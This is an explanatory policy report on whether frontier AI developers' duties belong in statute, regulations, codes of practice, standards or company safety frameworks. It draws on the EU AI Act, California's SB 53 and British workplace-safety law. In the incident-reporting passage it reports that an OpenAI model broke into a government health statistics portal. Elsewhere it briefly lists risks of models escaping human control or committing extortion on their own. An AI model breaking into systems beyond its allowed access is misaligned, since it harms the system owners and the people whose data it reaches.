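# Statute or regulations: where to put the detailed obligations of frontier AI developers

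## Statutes, regulations, codes and standards

Frontier AI is general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing systems. A government that regulates the companies building it must decide what those companies have to do and where to write the details. The details can go in an act of the legislature, in regulations or codes that officials can amend without a new act, or in documents that the companies and their auditors draw up. The European Union and California have made that choice, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. As of December 2026, Australia has announced a law but published no draft, and in Britain parliamentary committees are still asking for a bill.

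This report uses the definition of frontier AI in *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), under which a model stops being frontier as better ones appear. Lawmakers need a firmer test, so each law sets its own for which developers it covers. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) describes two of these tests. California's SB 53 covers developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), and it puts heavier duties on those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The EU's AI Act covers developers at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth as much, unless the EU's AI Office grants a waiver.

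Few companies work at this scale. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among them, and all four have signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI; Meta declined. The European Commission lists 28 signatories plus xAI in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but the safety chapter matters only to the few with the most advanced models.

### What developers may have to do

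Six obligations are in dispute: risk assessment, model evaluation, security, incident reporting, outside audit, and submission to a power to halt a model.

In a risk assessment, the developer works out which severe harms its model could cause, how likely they are and whether the risk is acceptable. California and the EU both list cyberattacks, models that escape human control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The EU also lists harmful manipulation, and California lists models that commit crimes such as extortion or theft on their own.

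Model evaluation means testing what a model can do, often by having people deliberately try to make it misbehave ("red-teaming"). Security mostly means protecting the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who steals the weights has the model without paying to train it, and without any safeguards the developer had put in place outside the model.

Incident reporting is the duty to tell a public authority when something goes wrong. A recent incident gives Australia a reason to want this duty. In June 2026 an OpenAI model broke into a government health statistics portal. OpenAI told the government in September, in a message to a generic inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

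How much an outside auditor learns about a model depends on access, which can range from sending the model queries to inspecting its weights and internal workings. A House of Commons committee heard in 2026 that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

The same committee wants a regulator that can pause risky training, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service. British regulators can at present neither test a model before release nor block it, as another parliamentary committee found in the report that ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* covers. It is easy to confuse such a power with a developer's promise to stop itself. Signatories of the EU code promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and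 otherwise to restrict, withhold or withdraw it. The judgment there is the company's own. (The AI Act separately empowers the Commission to require a withdrawal.)

Australia's plan of 10 November 2026 covers the first five obligations but does not mention a power to halt. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, lists a further duty, under which companies would have to respond to "updated standards and rules as technologies change". Who writes those standards and rules matters a good deal.

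### Who writes each kind of rule

Lawyers rank sources of law in a hierarchy, and the higher source prevails when two conflict. Statute (primary legislation) sits above regulations (secondary or delegated legislation). Codes sit below or beside regulations. Companies must follow a binding code. A code of practice describes one accepted way to meet a statutory duty, but companies may choose another. Specialist bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) develop technical standards. The safety framework, a developer's own document on how it assesses and limits severe risks, sits at the bottom.

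| Level | Who writes it | How it changes | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | The legislature passes another statute | The penalty in the statute |
| Regulations | A minister or agency, under a power in a statute | The minister or agency makes new ones under the same power | A penalty, within limits set by the statute |
| Binding code | A regulator, or an industry body whose draft the regulator registers | The regulator makes or registers a new version | Enforcement under the parent statute |
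| Code of practice | A regulator, or experts it convenes | The regulator issues or endorses a new version | No penalty for leaving the code as such; the company must show that it met the duty another way |
| Technical standard | A standards body | The body's committees revise it, usually by consensus | Nothing, unless a law gives the standard legal effect |
| Safety framework | The developer | The developer rewrites it | Nothing, unless a law binds the developer to it |

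The AI Act, whose passage European Sources Online traces, is a fair example of what statute involves. The Council of the EU, where national governments sit, settled its approach in December 2022, and the European Parliament settled its position in June 2023. The two reached a deal in December 2023, approved the text in the spring of 2024 and published it in July. An amendment has to pass through both institutions again. When the EU revised the Act in 2026, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council decided on 29 June (Council of the European Union, 2026).

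Regulations skip that process, but a court may strike them down if the minister who made them exceeded the power granted by the legislature. In the United States, the president can also issue executive orders, which Schuett and colleagues count as regulation although they follow a different procedure. President Biden's 2023 order imposed reporting requirements on developers of very large models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which required only his signature.

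The two lowest rows of the table include the word "unless" because a law can give legal effect to a standard or to a company's own document. In the EU, regulators presume that a company has met a legal requirement if it follows the matching standard from an officially appointed standards body. This is called a "presumption of conformity". In California, a large developer must publish a safety framework and can be fined up to $1 million per violation if it fails to follow it. A company can therefore write, and later change, a document that has legal force.

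### The EU's word "Regulation"

The AI Act is a statute, made by the European Parliament and the Council. Its full title begins "Regulation (EU) 2024/1689", which can mislead readers from the UK, the US or Australia. The European Union's *Types of legislation* defines a regulation as "a binding legislative act" that applies in its entirety across the Union.

Delegated acts and implementing acts are the EU's equivalents of what British or American lawyers would call regulations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can use a delegated act to supplement or amend non-essential elements of a statute, but not to broaden its scope, as EU Monitor's *Delegated regulation* explains. The Commission may change the AI Act's 10^25 threshold this way, for example. It uses implementing acts to lay down detail so that a statute works uniformly in every member state.

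The EU uses the word "Regulation" in the titles of both statutes and many lower acts, where it appears as "Delegated Regulation" or "Implementing Regulation". De Nederlandsche Bank (2011), the Dutch central bank, places plain Regulations at level 1 and the delegated and implementing kinds at level 2. "Primary legislation" also means an act of Parliament in Britain but the founding treaties in the EU. The safe course is to classify a text by who adopted it, whatever its title. It is statute if the European Parliament and the Council adopted it, and a lower rule if the Commission adopted it under a power in a statute.

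### Level and specificity

The level at which lawmakers put an obligation is one choice. How specific they make it is another, and arguments about AI law often run the two together. "Do not drive faster than 70 miles per hour" is a rule: it prescribes the conduct. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle, which states the aim and leaves the means to the driver. A legislature could enact either sentence, and so could a transport minister. (Rules and principles each have their costs for the companies that must comply, which is a separate argument.)

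Schuett and colleagues hold that lower levels are always more specific than the levels above them, and that highly specific legislation is rare. The first claim is close to true by construction within a single chain of documents, since the lower document exists to fill in the higher one, but it does not hold across jurisdictions. California and the EU set similar kinds of deadlines for reporting incidents, which Kodama and Chen compare, but at nearly opposite ends of the hierarchy. California's statute allows 15 days for a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice has a finer scale, with 2 days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

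Regulations can also be vague. Britain's financial regulator has made binding rules that require firms to treat customers fairly, which leaves banks to work out much of what that means in practice. Specificity can also change while the legal level stays the same. Schuett and colleagues recount that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began with detailed requirements for power plants and moved towards principles from the 1990s.

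Neither choice determines whether a company has to obey. California's statute requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they protect their unreleased weights, but lets them decide how strong that protection should be. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is far more exact. Signatories must guard against, among others, outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. But signing the code is voluntary, while developers can be fined for breaching the vaguer Californian duty.

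### One duty, from statute to standard

In a survey of 51 experts on AI safety and governance that Schuett and colleagues cite, 98% agreed that companies building the most advanced systems should test them for dangerous capabilities. Specialists agree less on a written definition of what counts as a test.

Much of the difficulty is elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do. Two developers could both test the same model and reach different conclusions. One might put a list of questions to the finished product, see it refuse most of them, and report that it is safe. The other might remove the refusals, give the model web access and software tools, let it try each task many times, and find that it succeeds.

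The examples below show how the duty could look at successive levels. The statute and code examples paraphrase EU texts, and the others are invented for illustration.

- Statute (the AI Act): providers of the most advanced models must evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must include adversarial testing.
- Regulations (illustrative): "The tests must cover biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber capabilities. The developer must send the results to the regulator at least 30 days before release."
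- Code of practice (the EU's): testers should draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could. They should have adequate access, where appropriate to the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough time, for which 20 business days will usually do.
- Technical standard (illustrative): "Give the model each of the 150 tasks ten times, with web search and a code interpreter. Report the share of tasks solved at least once."
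- Safety framework (illustrative): "If the model solves more than 40% of the virology tasks, we will withhold it until an outside team has tested our safeguards."

The illustrative regulations would specify what to test for and when to report, but the first developer, the one with the list of questions, could satisfy them with the same weak test. It would clearly fall short only at the level of the code and below.

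A government need not use every level. For this duty, the EU skipped regulations and went from statute to a code of practice. A level can also refer to a lower one that does not exist yet. The AI Act mentions standardised protocols, but in 2024 Schuett and colleagues found that best practices for such tests did not exist. The developer's own document is the easiest to produce. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has published a template framework that a company can fill in, with headings for each category of risk and for how to choose suitable evaluations.

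### One industry under a general act

"Sector-specific" has two meanings in this debate. In Britain it usually refers to the existing arrangement, in which the regulators of finance, medicine and other industries each deal with AI in their own industry. It can also describe rules for a single industry made under a general act. For example, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 places general duties on nearly every employer in Britain, and separate regulations under it cover industries such as quarrying and commercial diving. A legislature could treat AI the same way. A framework act, which sets aims, general duties and powers and leaves most detail to lower rules, would cover many industries, and one set of regulations or one code would apply only to frontier developers.

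Some want the legislature to set the duties and powers in statute, and ministers or regulators to write the detail in regulations and codes. Others want the statute itself to contain the main obligations, including deadlines and fines. A third group would leave most of the detail to developers' own safety frameworks and have independent verifiers, licensed or registered by a government, check the developers' practices.

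## The case for putting the detail in regulations and codes

Supporters of putting the detail in regulations and codes argue that frontier AI changes quickly and nobody yet knows what the right detailed rules are, so a legislature that wrote them into statute now would probably fix the wrong ones in place. The British Parliament responded to a similar problem in workplace safety in 1974, when it passed a single act of general duties and let ministers and a regulator replace a century's accumulation of detailed law with regulations and codes.

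### Workplace safety in Britain

In 1970, about 1,000 people a year were dying at work in Britain, and half a million were being injured. The employment secretary, Barbara Castle, appointed a committee under Lord Robens, the chairman of the National Coal Board, to review the law. According to Ashton's *Reflections on Robens* (2022), the committee found nine main groups of statutes, with nearly 500 sets of regulations beneath them. In England, seven inspectorates answering to five government departments shared enforcement. Parliament had tended to add each law after a particular disaster or abuse.

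The committee thought that much of this detail missed the point. Only one in six of the accidents that employers reported under the Factories Act involved a breach of a specific regulation. The rules covered machine guards, ventilation and lighting, and neglected training and the way managers organised the work. They also aged badly. With new chemicals and processes arriving all the time, keeping the law current was "an endless and increasingly hopeless task". A new regulation took five years on average from first draft to final text, and one took fifteen. (Those were delays in making regulations, so they are evidence for codes over regulations, and not for regulations over statutes.)

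On the day the Robens report came out in July 1972, the employment secretary, Maurice Macmillan, told the House of Commons that it recommended a single framework of legislation and a national authority to run it (Hansard, 1972). An act would state clearly who is responsible for safety. Regulations, fewer and simpler than before, would sit under the act, and codes of practice under those would contain most of the detail. The committee generally preferred a code to a regulation because employers would find a code easier to understand, the authority would find it easier to change, and a code could raise standards where a regulation tends to set a minimum. The committee acknowledged that this meant "some degree of recession from direct Parliamentary control", which it thought inevitable.

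The Trades Union Congress (TUC) had told the committee nearly the opposite. It wanted the act itself to set out the safety code in broad, clear terms, and it expected standards to fall if inspectors could prosecute only for breaches of general duties. Neil Kinnock, then a Labour backbencher, mocked the philosophy as the belief that less law would bring more safety. The committee answered that employers should solve more of their own problems under codes, freeing inspectors to deal with the serious ones, which would still be strictly regulated. The TUC kept its objections but joined the employers' confederation in asking the government to legislate quickly.

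The unions had a point about general duties. In the final act, employers' general duties apply only "so far as is reasonably practicable", a qualification that ministers accepted to get the duties passed. Ministers can use regulations under the act to impose duties without that qualification.

### What an approved code does in court

The general duties in the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* are short. Section 7, for example, requires every employee to take reasonable care for their own safety and that of others affected by their work. Sections 15 to 17 provide for regulations and codes of practice that set out the detail.

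Section 15 gives ministers a wide power to make regulations. These may repeal or modify older safety statutes, apply to a single site, or refer to an outside document "as revised or re-issued from time to time". When a standards body updates a standard referred to in this way, the legal requirement changes without a new regulation.

Under section 16, HSE may write a code itself or approve one written by somebody else, such as an industry association. It must first consult the government departments and other bodies it thinks appropriate, and then obtain the minister's consent. The same steps apply when HSE revises a code or withdraws its approval. The section does not require a vote in Parliament.

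Under section 17, breaking an approved code is not an offence. But if a prosecutor charges a company with breaching the underlying duty, and proves that the company departed from a part of the code relevant to a point in the case, the court must treat that point as proved unless the company satisfies it that it complied in some other way.

Suppose Parliament copied this for frontier AI. A statute requires developers to test their models adequately before release, and an approved code specifies 20 business days of testing. A developer releases a model after testing it for five days. That is not an offence in itself, but if the regulator prosecutes for inadequate testing, it can put the code before the court and show that the developer did not follow it. The developer then loses on that point unless it persuades the court that five days were adequate, perhaps because it ran thousands of tests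 in parallel.

A developer with a better method than the code's can use it straight away, without waiting for anyone to revise the code, as long as it is ready to defend the method later. This is attractive in a field where methods change every few months. However, section 17 does not guarantee that a company that follows the code has complied, whereas the EU's presumption of conformity favours companies that follow the standard.

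The 1974 act is still in force, with changes up to July 2026, and Ashton notes that many countries have adopted or adapted the Robens approach. It may be harder to apply to frontier AI, which lacks the proven practice that the Robens committee could draw on. The committee could point to firms whose methods visibly worked, including one it visited that had an accident rate about a fifth of its industry's, and it saw the task as bringing everyone else up to the level of the best. The few companies at the frontier of AI are already the best firms there are, and severe harms are too rare for anyone to compare the companies' records as Robens compared factories. A code for them would therefore have to set out methods that are still being tested.

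### The details that the Tony Blair Institute would keep out of statute

*Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, a joint paper published by the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, in September 2024, sets out this position most fully for frontier AI in Britain. The Labour government was then drafting an AI bill, which has yet to appear. It was meant to make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and put the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models, on a statutory footing.

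The paper recommends that technical details should "largely not be codified in primary legislation". It gives five examples: thresholds, requirements, model access, evaluation metrics and reporting formats. "Requirements" is a surprisingly large item to find on a list of technical details. Elsewhere the paper wants the bill to impose binding duties of risk management and reporting on well-resourced developers, so the likeliest reading is that the act would name the duties and leave almost everything about their content to others. (Critics have a name for a statute that goes too far in this direction, a skeleton act.)

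The paper's argument is most developed for thresholds, the tests that decide which models the law covers. The EU's threshold is based on training computation, while SB 1047, a Californian bill of 2024, used a training cost of $100 million. Both are proxies for how dangerous a model is, and both may become less accurate. Training costs could fall, and someone could build a small, cheap model for a harmful purpose. The paper predicts that regulators will need to combine several measures and update them over time, but nobody has yet worked out how to define such a composite. It concludes that putting a number in statute would be premature.

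On model access, the paper argues that some evaluations may require a model's weights or training data as well as the ability to send it queries. It asks for a clear justification each time, because wider access puts trade secrets at risk and other governments may demand the same. On evaluation metrics, it argues that researchers have not settled how to evaluate a model effectively. It gives no separate argument for reporting formats.

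At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to assess the risks of their models, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would stay within them, and have a process for models that exceed them. The paper calls these promises sensible but advises against copying them into an act, since some would translate badly into legal duties and many companies had signed several overlapping sets. It considers Britain's Automated Vehicles Bill a better example to follow because the bill is clear about its intention and flexible about how to carry it out.

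The plan does not identify a regulator ready to take on the delegated detail. The paper would leave it to "competent and sufficiently resourced authorities", but it also describes many existing regulators as short of money, powers and AI expertise. It opposes making the AI Safety Institute a regulator, because companies might then stop cooperating with it. A new regulator "may eventually be needed". Until then, ministers could have powers to penalise companies, with safeguards against political use.

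Jakob Mökander of the institute wrote the paper with five co-authors, among them Helen Margetts and Robert Trager of Oxford University and Nitarshan Rajkumar, a former adviser to the technology secretary. Of the nine listed contributors, four work for companies (Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, Owen Larter of Microsoft, Rebecca Stimson of Meta and Max Fenkell of Scale AI) and five come from universities, think tanks and research bodies. According to the editor's notes, neither contributing nor co-writing implies agreement with every point, so the paper can't be taken as the position of Anthropic or Meta. Still, companies that expect to be consulted on the detail have an obvious interest in postponing it.

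Another contributor, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, also co-wrote *From Principles to Rules*, which the paper cites when it recommends a principles-based approach. The two works overlap too much to count as independent support for each other.

### Eight questions for each requirement

Schuett and colleagues are more systematic. They ask eight questions about each requirement, rather than asking whether AI law as a whole should be detailed.

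Four of the questions set a ceiling on how specific the requirement should be.

1. How well do people understand the risk? If nobody can trace the chain of events that leads to harm, a specific rule may miss the danger, or may burden companies for nothing.
2. Is it clear what conduct would reduce the risk? It helps if best practices exist and work in much the same way for every company.
3. How important is legal certainty? The more it matters, the stronger the case for a specific rule, although a long list of technical rules can be hard to follow too.
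4. Do the companies' incentives match the aim of the law? If so, lawmakers can leave them room. If not, lawmakers should prescribe conduct or watch closely how companies interpret their duties.

The other four decide who should write the detail: the legislature, a regulator or a standards body.

5. Who has the expertise and information, or could acquire them?
6. How often will the requirement need to change, and how hard is it for each body to change it? (Schuett and colleagues expect legislatures to be slowest, but note that standards bodies can be slow as well.)
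7. Do the writer's own incentives match the aim? A regulator that cares only about preventing accidents may ignore the cost to innovation, and a standards body full of industry representatives may neglect harm to everyone else.
8. Can the body that delegates the task supervise the body that receives it, and take the task back?

The framework has no weights and no scoring, so two people could answer the same questions differently and end up in different places. Schuett and colleagues themselves call it a coarse tool. They applied it to nine safety practices from a list that the British government published in 2023, with these results:

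| Practice | How specific | Who should supply the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Rather abstract for now | Developers, with regulators overseeing them |
| Model evaluations and red-teaming | Rather abstract for now | Mostly developers |
| Reporting and information-sharing | Quite specific | Regulators |
| Security, including model weights | In the middle | Regulators and standards bodies, with help from national security experts |
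| Channels for outsiders to report flaws | Specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for flaws peculiar to AI | Regulators for software flaws; standards bodies and developers do more on AI flaws |
| Labels on AI-generated material | Rather specific where older standards exist | Standards bodies, drawing on developers' expertise |
| Research on AI risks | Relatively abstract | Government institutes suggest topics; researchers choose the methods |
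| Preventing misuse | Quite abstract | Standards bodies set goals; developers choose the means |
| Controls on training data | Quite abstract for now | Mostly developers, under high-level principles |

The case for regulations is clearest for reporting requirements. It is fairly obvious what information a government should ask for. Companies have a motive to withhold some of it to protect their intellectual property, so a vague duty would encourage incomplete answers. Regulators routinely collect information from companies, and they are less open to industry influence than standards bodies are.

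Security came out in the middle. Protecting a model depends on the details of each company's systems, and researchers have only recently begun to study attacks specific to AI. But governments already employ people who know how hostile states steal secrets, and much of that knowledge applies to protecting models.

Schuett and colleagues advise against detailed requirements for evaluations at any level, including in standards. The best way to draw out a model's abilities can differ between models, and most of the people who know how to do it for a given model work for the company that built it.

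Safety frameworks are a difficult case for the view that regulators should write the detailed rules. A detailed requirement would specify which capabilities count as dangerous, when to test for them and what to do if they are found. Schuett and colleagues judge that legislators, regulators and standards bodies are all badly placed to write such a requirement, because these bodies lack the expertise and the companies' internal information, and the content may need to change faster than any of them usually works. Schuett and colleagues recommend that developers write their own frameworks and regulators concentrate on overseeing them.

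*From Principles to Rules* gives good reasons to keep most technical detail out of statute, but much weaker reasons to have a minister or regulator write it instead. Officials could write the detail for reporting, security and ordinary software flaws. Companies would still decide the detail for evaluations and safety frameworks, at least at first, and these two practices matter most to whether anyone notices a dangerous model in time.

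Schuett and colleagues are also more willing than the Tony Blair Institute to put something substantial in the act. They think legislation on safety frameworks could be at least as specific as the Seoul commitments, which the institute's paper did not want a government to codify.

### What the argument assumes

*From Principles to Rules* recommends starting with binding principles, such as a requirement that developers reduce risks to an acceptable level, and adding specific rules as best practices emerge and regulators learn. In the meantime, developers would need heavy oversight. They might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, before each release. Outside auditors would check whether developers had followed their own policies, and some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices.

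Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions on which all this depends:

- A. Frontier AI poses risks that nobody understands well and that change quickly.
- B. Many safety practices are at an early stage.
- C. Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- D. Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- E. Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- F. Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
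- G. Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

The reason for Assumption C is that developers employ many of the leading safety researchers, pay them more than universities can and give them full access to the models. Assumption G is based on the developers' size, since they are a handful of very large companies that can afford the lawyers.

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that Assumption D gives reasons for both specific rules and principles. A vague principle gives companies that want to cut corners room to do so, but such companies will also look for loopholes in a specific rule and do only what it literally requires. Schuett and colleagues leave this unresolved and call for close oversight either way.

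Assumption E poses a problem for the wider case for putting the detail in regulations and codes. It is a reason to keep regulators from writing detailed rules too early, but regulators would write the regulations and codes. The proposed remedy is to build up their expertise urgently.

Schuett and colleagues accept that a regime with more rules might be better if one or more of the assumptions fails. They say it would be favoured if adequate safety measures exist and lawmakers can write them down, if people outside the companies can improve those measures as well as people inside them can, and if legal certainty is a main aim of the policy.

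### Are safety practices still immature?

The evidence for assumption B dates from 2024 or earlier, which is old for this field. Laws and codes from 2025 show that drafters can now be specific about several practices that Schuett and colleagues considered too new for specific rules.

The change is clearest in incident reporting, where specific rules were already expected to work. A government drafting a reporting duty today can copy the deadlines in California's SB 53 or the EU's code of practice. More research would not have got OpenAI's message about the Australian health portal to the government any sooner.

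Drafters can now also be more precise about security than asking for it to be "adequate". The EU's code specifies exactly which attackers a developer must be able to withstand, though somebody still has to work out which defences would stop them.

Evaluations are harder to judge. The EU code's instructions to testers are at least a draft of the best practice that Schuett and colleagues could not find in 2024. But they mostly cover the conditions of a good test, and each developer still decides what result would make the risk unacceptable. The drafters' choice of 20 business days for testing is also not evidence that this is long enough to find out what a model can do.

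The House of Commons committee heard that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access to models. This legal gap is part of the reason evaluation practices are still immature. Without access, evaluators cannot compare different companies' models, which makes it difficult to write a common standard. This is a reason to question the Tony Blair Institute's inclusion of model access among the details to delegate. A legislature could put the right of access in the act and let regulators decide the degree of access, and the practices might then mature faster.

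Assumption B still holds for the hardest questions, which are how to be confident that a test has found a dangerous capability and what level of danger should stop a release. It no longer holds for reporting, and it is weaker than it was for security. Anyone who wants to keep reporting deadlines out of statute now needs a different reason, such as that regulations are easier to amend. Mature practices make it possible to write specific rules, but they do not by themselves favour statute, because a regulator can write a 15-day deadline as easily as a legislature can.

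## How the EU's AI Act leaves the detail to a code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. Thirteen independent experts, rather than a legislature or regulator, wrote the specific deadlines for a code of practice that companies can decline to sign. The Act covers evaluation, risk assessment and security just as briefly, so most of the working detail is in the code. The Act's duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, so there is now some evidence of how this arrangement works.

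### The duties in the Act

The Act places its duties on "providers". A provider is anyone who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market, according to the definition quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing. That covers frontier developers who do business in Europe and many smaller companies.

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of free open-source models are exempt from the first two duties but not the last two, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024).

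Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act's definition of that term is long. Roughly, it means a risk that comes from the abilities of the most capable models, that could do serious harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and that could spread widely as other companies build on the model. In practice the threshold of 10^25 FLOP does most of the sorting. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the provider of such a model must:

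- evaluate it, including by adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report them to the AI Office along with possible corrective measures;
- ensure "an adequate level" of cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

These four duties take up about 120 words in the Act. Those words don't specify how long a company must test, which attackers it must guard against, or how much risk is too much.

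### What the code adds

The code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright spell out the obligations in Article 53, and the Safety and Security chapter spells out those in Article 55. The transparency chapter is mostly administrative. It includes a standard form for describing a model's design, training data and energy use, and signatories normally have 14 days to answer a request for information from a company that builds on their model.

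The Safety and Security chapter is much more demanding. Each signatory must write a safety framework. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the code requires the framework to define and explain tiers of risk, describe the safeguards for each tier, and predict when the company's models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. The framework must also explain how advice from outsiders, including governments, affects the company's decisions to develop or release a model.

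The Act therefore leaves the detail to the code, and the code leaves much of it to each developer's own safety framework. This is close to what Schuett and colleagues recommended for such frameworks. On paper, the AI Office has some real oversight. A signatory must send it an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming the framework, and must review the framework at least once a year after a model goes on the market.

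Before releasing a model, a signatory also sends the AI Office a Model Report, which sets out the risks it found, how it tested for them, what outside evaluators concluded and what safeguards it has put in place. The signatory must keep records of its safety work for at least ten years.

The chapter also covers how the company organises itself. Commitment 8 requires each signatory to allocate four responsibilities, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) names as risk oversight (supervising from the top), risk ownership (managing the risk), support and monitoring (helping and watching those managers), and assurance (checking that the whole arrangement works). The people in these roles must have enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the job. Article 55 does not mention company organisation, although it would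 be hard to assess and mitigate risks reliably without some arrangement of this kind.

### Risk assessment from the Act to the code

The Act's 33-word sentence on risk assessment covers systemic risks that may stem from developing a model, placing it on the market or using it, but prescribes no method. The code sets out a procedure for the assessment, which the developer must complete before the model goes on the market.

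1. The developer lists the risks. It draws on general research, on what it knows about its own model and on reports of past incidents, and it must include the risks that the code specifies. For each risk it writes scenarios of how the harm could come about.
2. It gathers evidence. This means reviewing research and forecasts, consulting experts, and testing the model with benchmarks, red-teaming and experiments on how much the model helps people to carry out a harmful task. Some testing must be open-ended, in case the model has abilities that nobody thought to look for.
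3. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, in numbers or in broader categories.
4. It compares the result with its tiers. These must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond anything the company's models have reached.
5. It decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it adds safeguards or restricts or withdraws the model, and then starts the assessment again.

After release, the developer keeps monitoring the model, and it must repeat the assessment if its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold.

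The fourth step includes a safety margin, one of the more useful parts of the code. Suppose a developer sets its next tier for cyberattacks at breaking into a well-defended test network in 20% of attempts, and its new model succeeds in 12%. Under the code, the developer must still allow for weak testing, abilities that emerge after the assessment and users who get round the safeguards. If it has set the margin at ten percentage points, it has to treat the model as having reached the tier.

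But in this example the developer chose both the 20% and the ten points. Another signatory could choose 40% and five points, follow the same steps, and release a more dangerous model. It would have to justify those figures to the AI Office, which could object, but the code sets no figures for the AI Office to compare them with.

The code is firmer on outside testing. Signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and must not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith. They need not give access if an equally safe model is already available. The code therefore partly guarantees access, but only to signatories' models.

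The AI Act requires developers to report incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice sets specific deadlines, ranging from 2 to 15 days, and requires signatories to keep their reports up to date and store them for at least five years.

### The code's legal effect

Some commentators credit companies that follow the code with a "presumption of conformity". The Act does not. Article 55 distinguishes between three positions:

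| What the developer does | What Article 55 provides |
|---|---|
| Follows a code of practice | The developer may rely on the code "to demonstrate compliance", until a harmonised standard is published |
| Complies with a European harmonised standard | The developer has a presumption of conformity, as far as the standard covers the duty |
| Does neither | The developer must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses |

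A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Standards under the Act have been late, and the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) acknowledges this for high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models still work from the code of practice.

The distinction would matter if a developer tested a model exactly as the code prescribes, released it, and then discovered a dangerous ability that the tests had missed. If the developer had followed a harmonised standard for testing instead, the Commission would have to start by presuming that it had met its duty to evaluate the model. The developer could offer its adherence to the code as evidence of compliance, but the Commission could still conclude that Article 55 required more. Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* reports that the code's stated objectives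 include a warning that following the code alone does not guarantee compliance.

In practice the gap is probably narrower. On 1 August 2025 the Commission published an opinion that the code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* records that the AI Board, which represents the member states, also found the code adequate. After publishing that opinion, the Commission would find it awkward to fine a company that had followed every measure. It would have a much easier case against a signatory that claimed to follow the code but did not.

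Britain's approved codes on workplace safety put a similar burden on companies that depart from them, but only in court, if they are prosecuted. A developer that does not follow the EU's code has to persuade the Commission that it complies, and the Commission can also fine it.

### The Commission's other tools

A voluntary code might never have appeared, or might have turned out weak. The Act as the EU passed it in 2024 gave the Commission two powers for dealing with this. It could approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" across the Union, a phrase that the Act left undefined. And if the code was not ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office judged it inadequate, the Commission could write common rules for Articles 53 and 55 itself, again by implementing act. (The EU amended the Act in July 2026, so anyone who wants to rely on either power should check the current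 text.)

The second power gave companies a reason to take part in the drafting, because the alternative to a code they had helped to shape was binding rules from the Commission. The Commission did not need to use this power. The experts finished the code 23 days before the deadline, and the Commission endorsed it with one day left. The endorsement was an opinion, and the code remained voluntary.

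The compute threshold is in the Act itself, but the Commission can change it by delegated act and add other criteria as the technology changes. A developer that wants a waiver has to argue that its model's particular characteristics keep it from posing a systemic risk. The power to change the threshold partly meets the Tony Blair Institute's objection to numbers in statute, since companies get a clear test on the first day and officials can still replace it. The Commission may not act in time, however, and the figure was still 10^25 in 2026.

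### Who wrote the code and who signed it

According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the 13 experts worked with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model developers, small businesses, academics, AI safety experts, copyright holders and civil society groups. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission in alarm at the third draft, because it made the assessment of various risks to fundamental rights and democracy "suddenly entirely voluntary".

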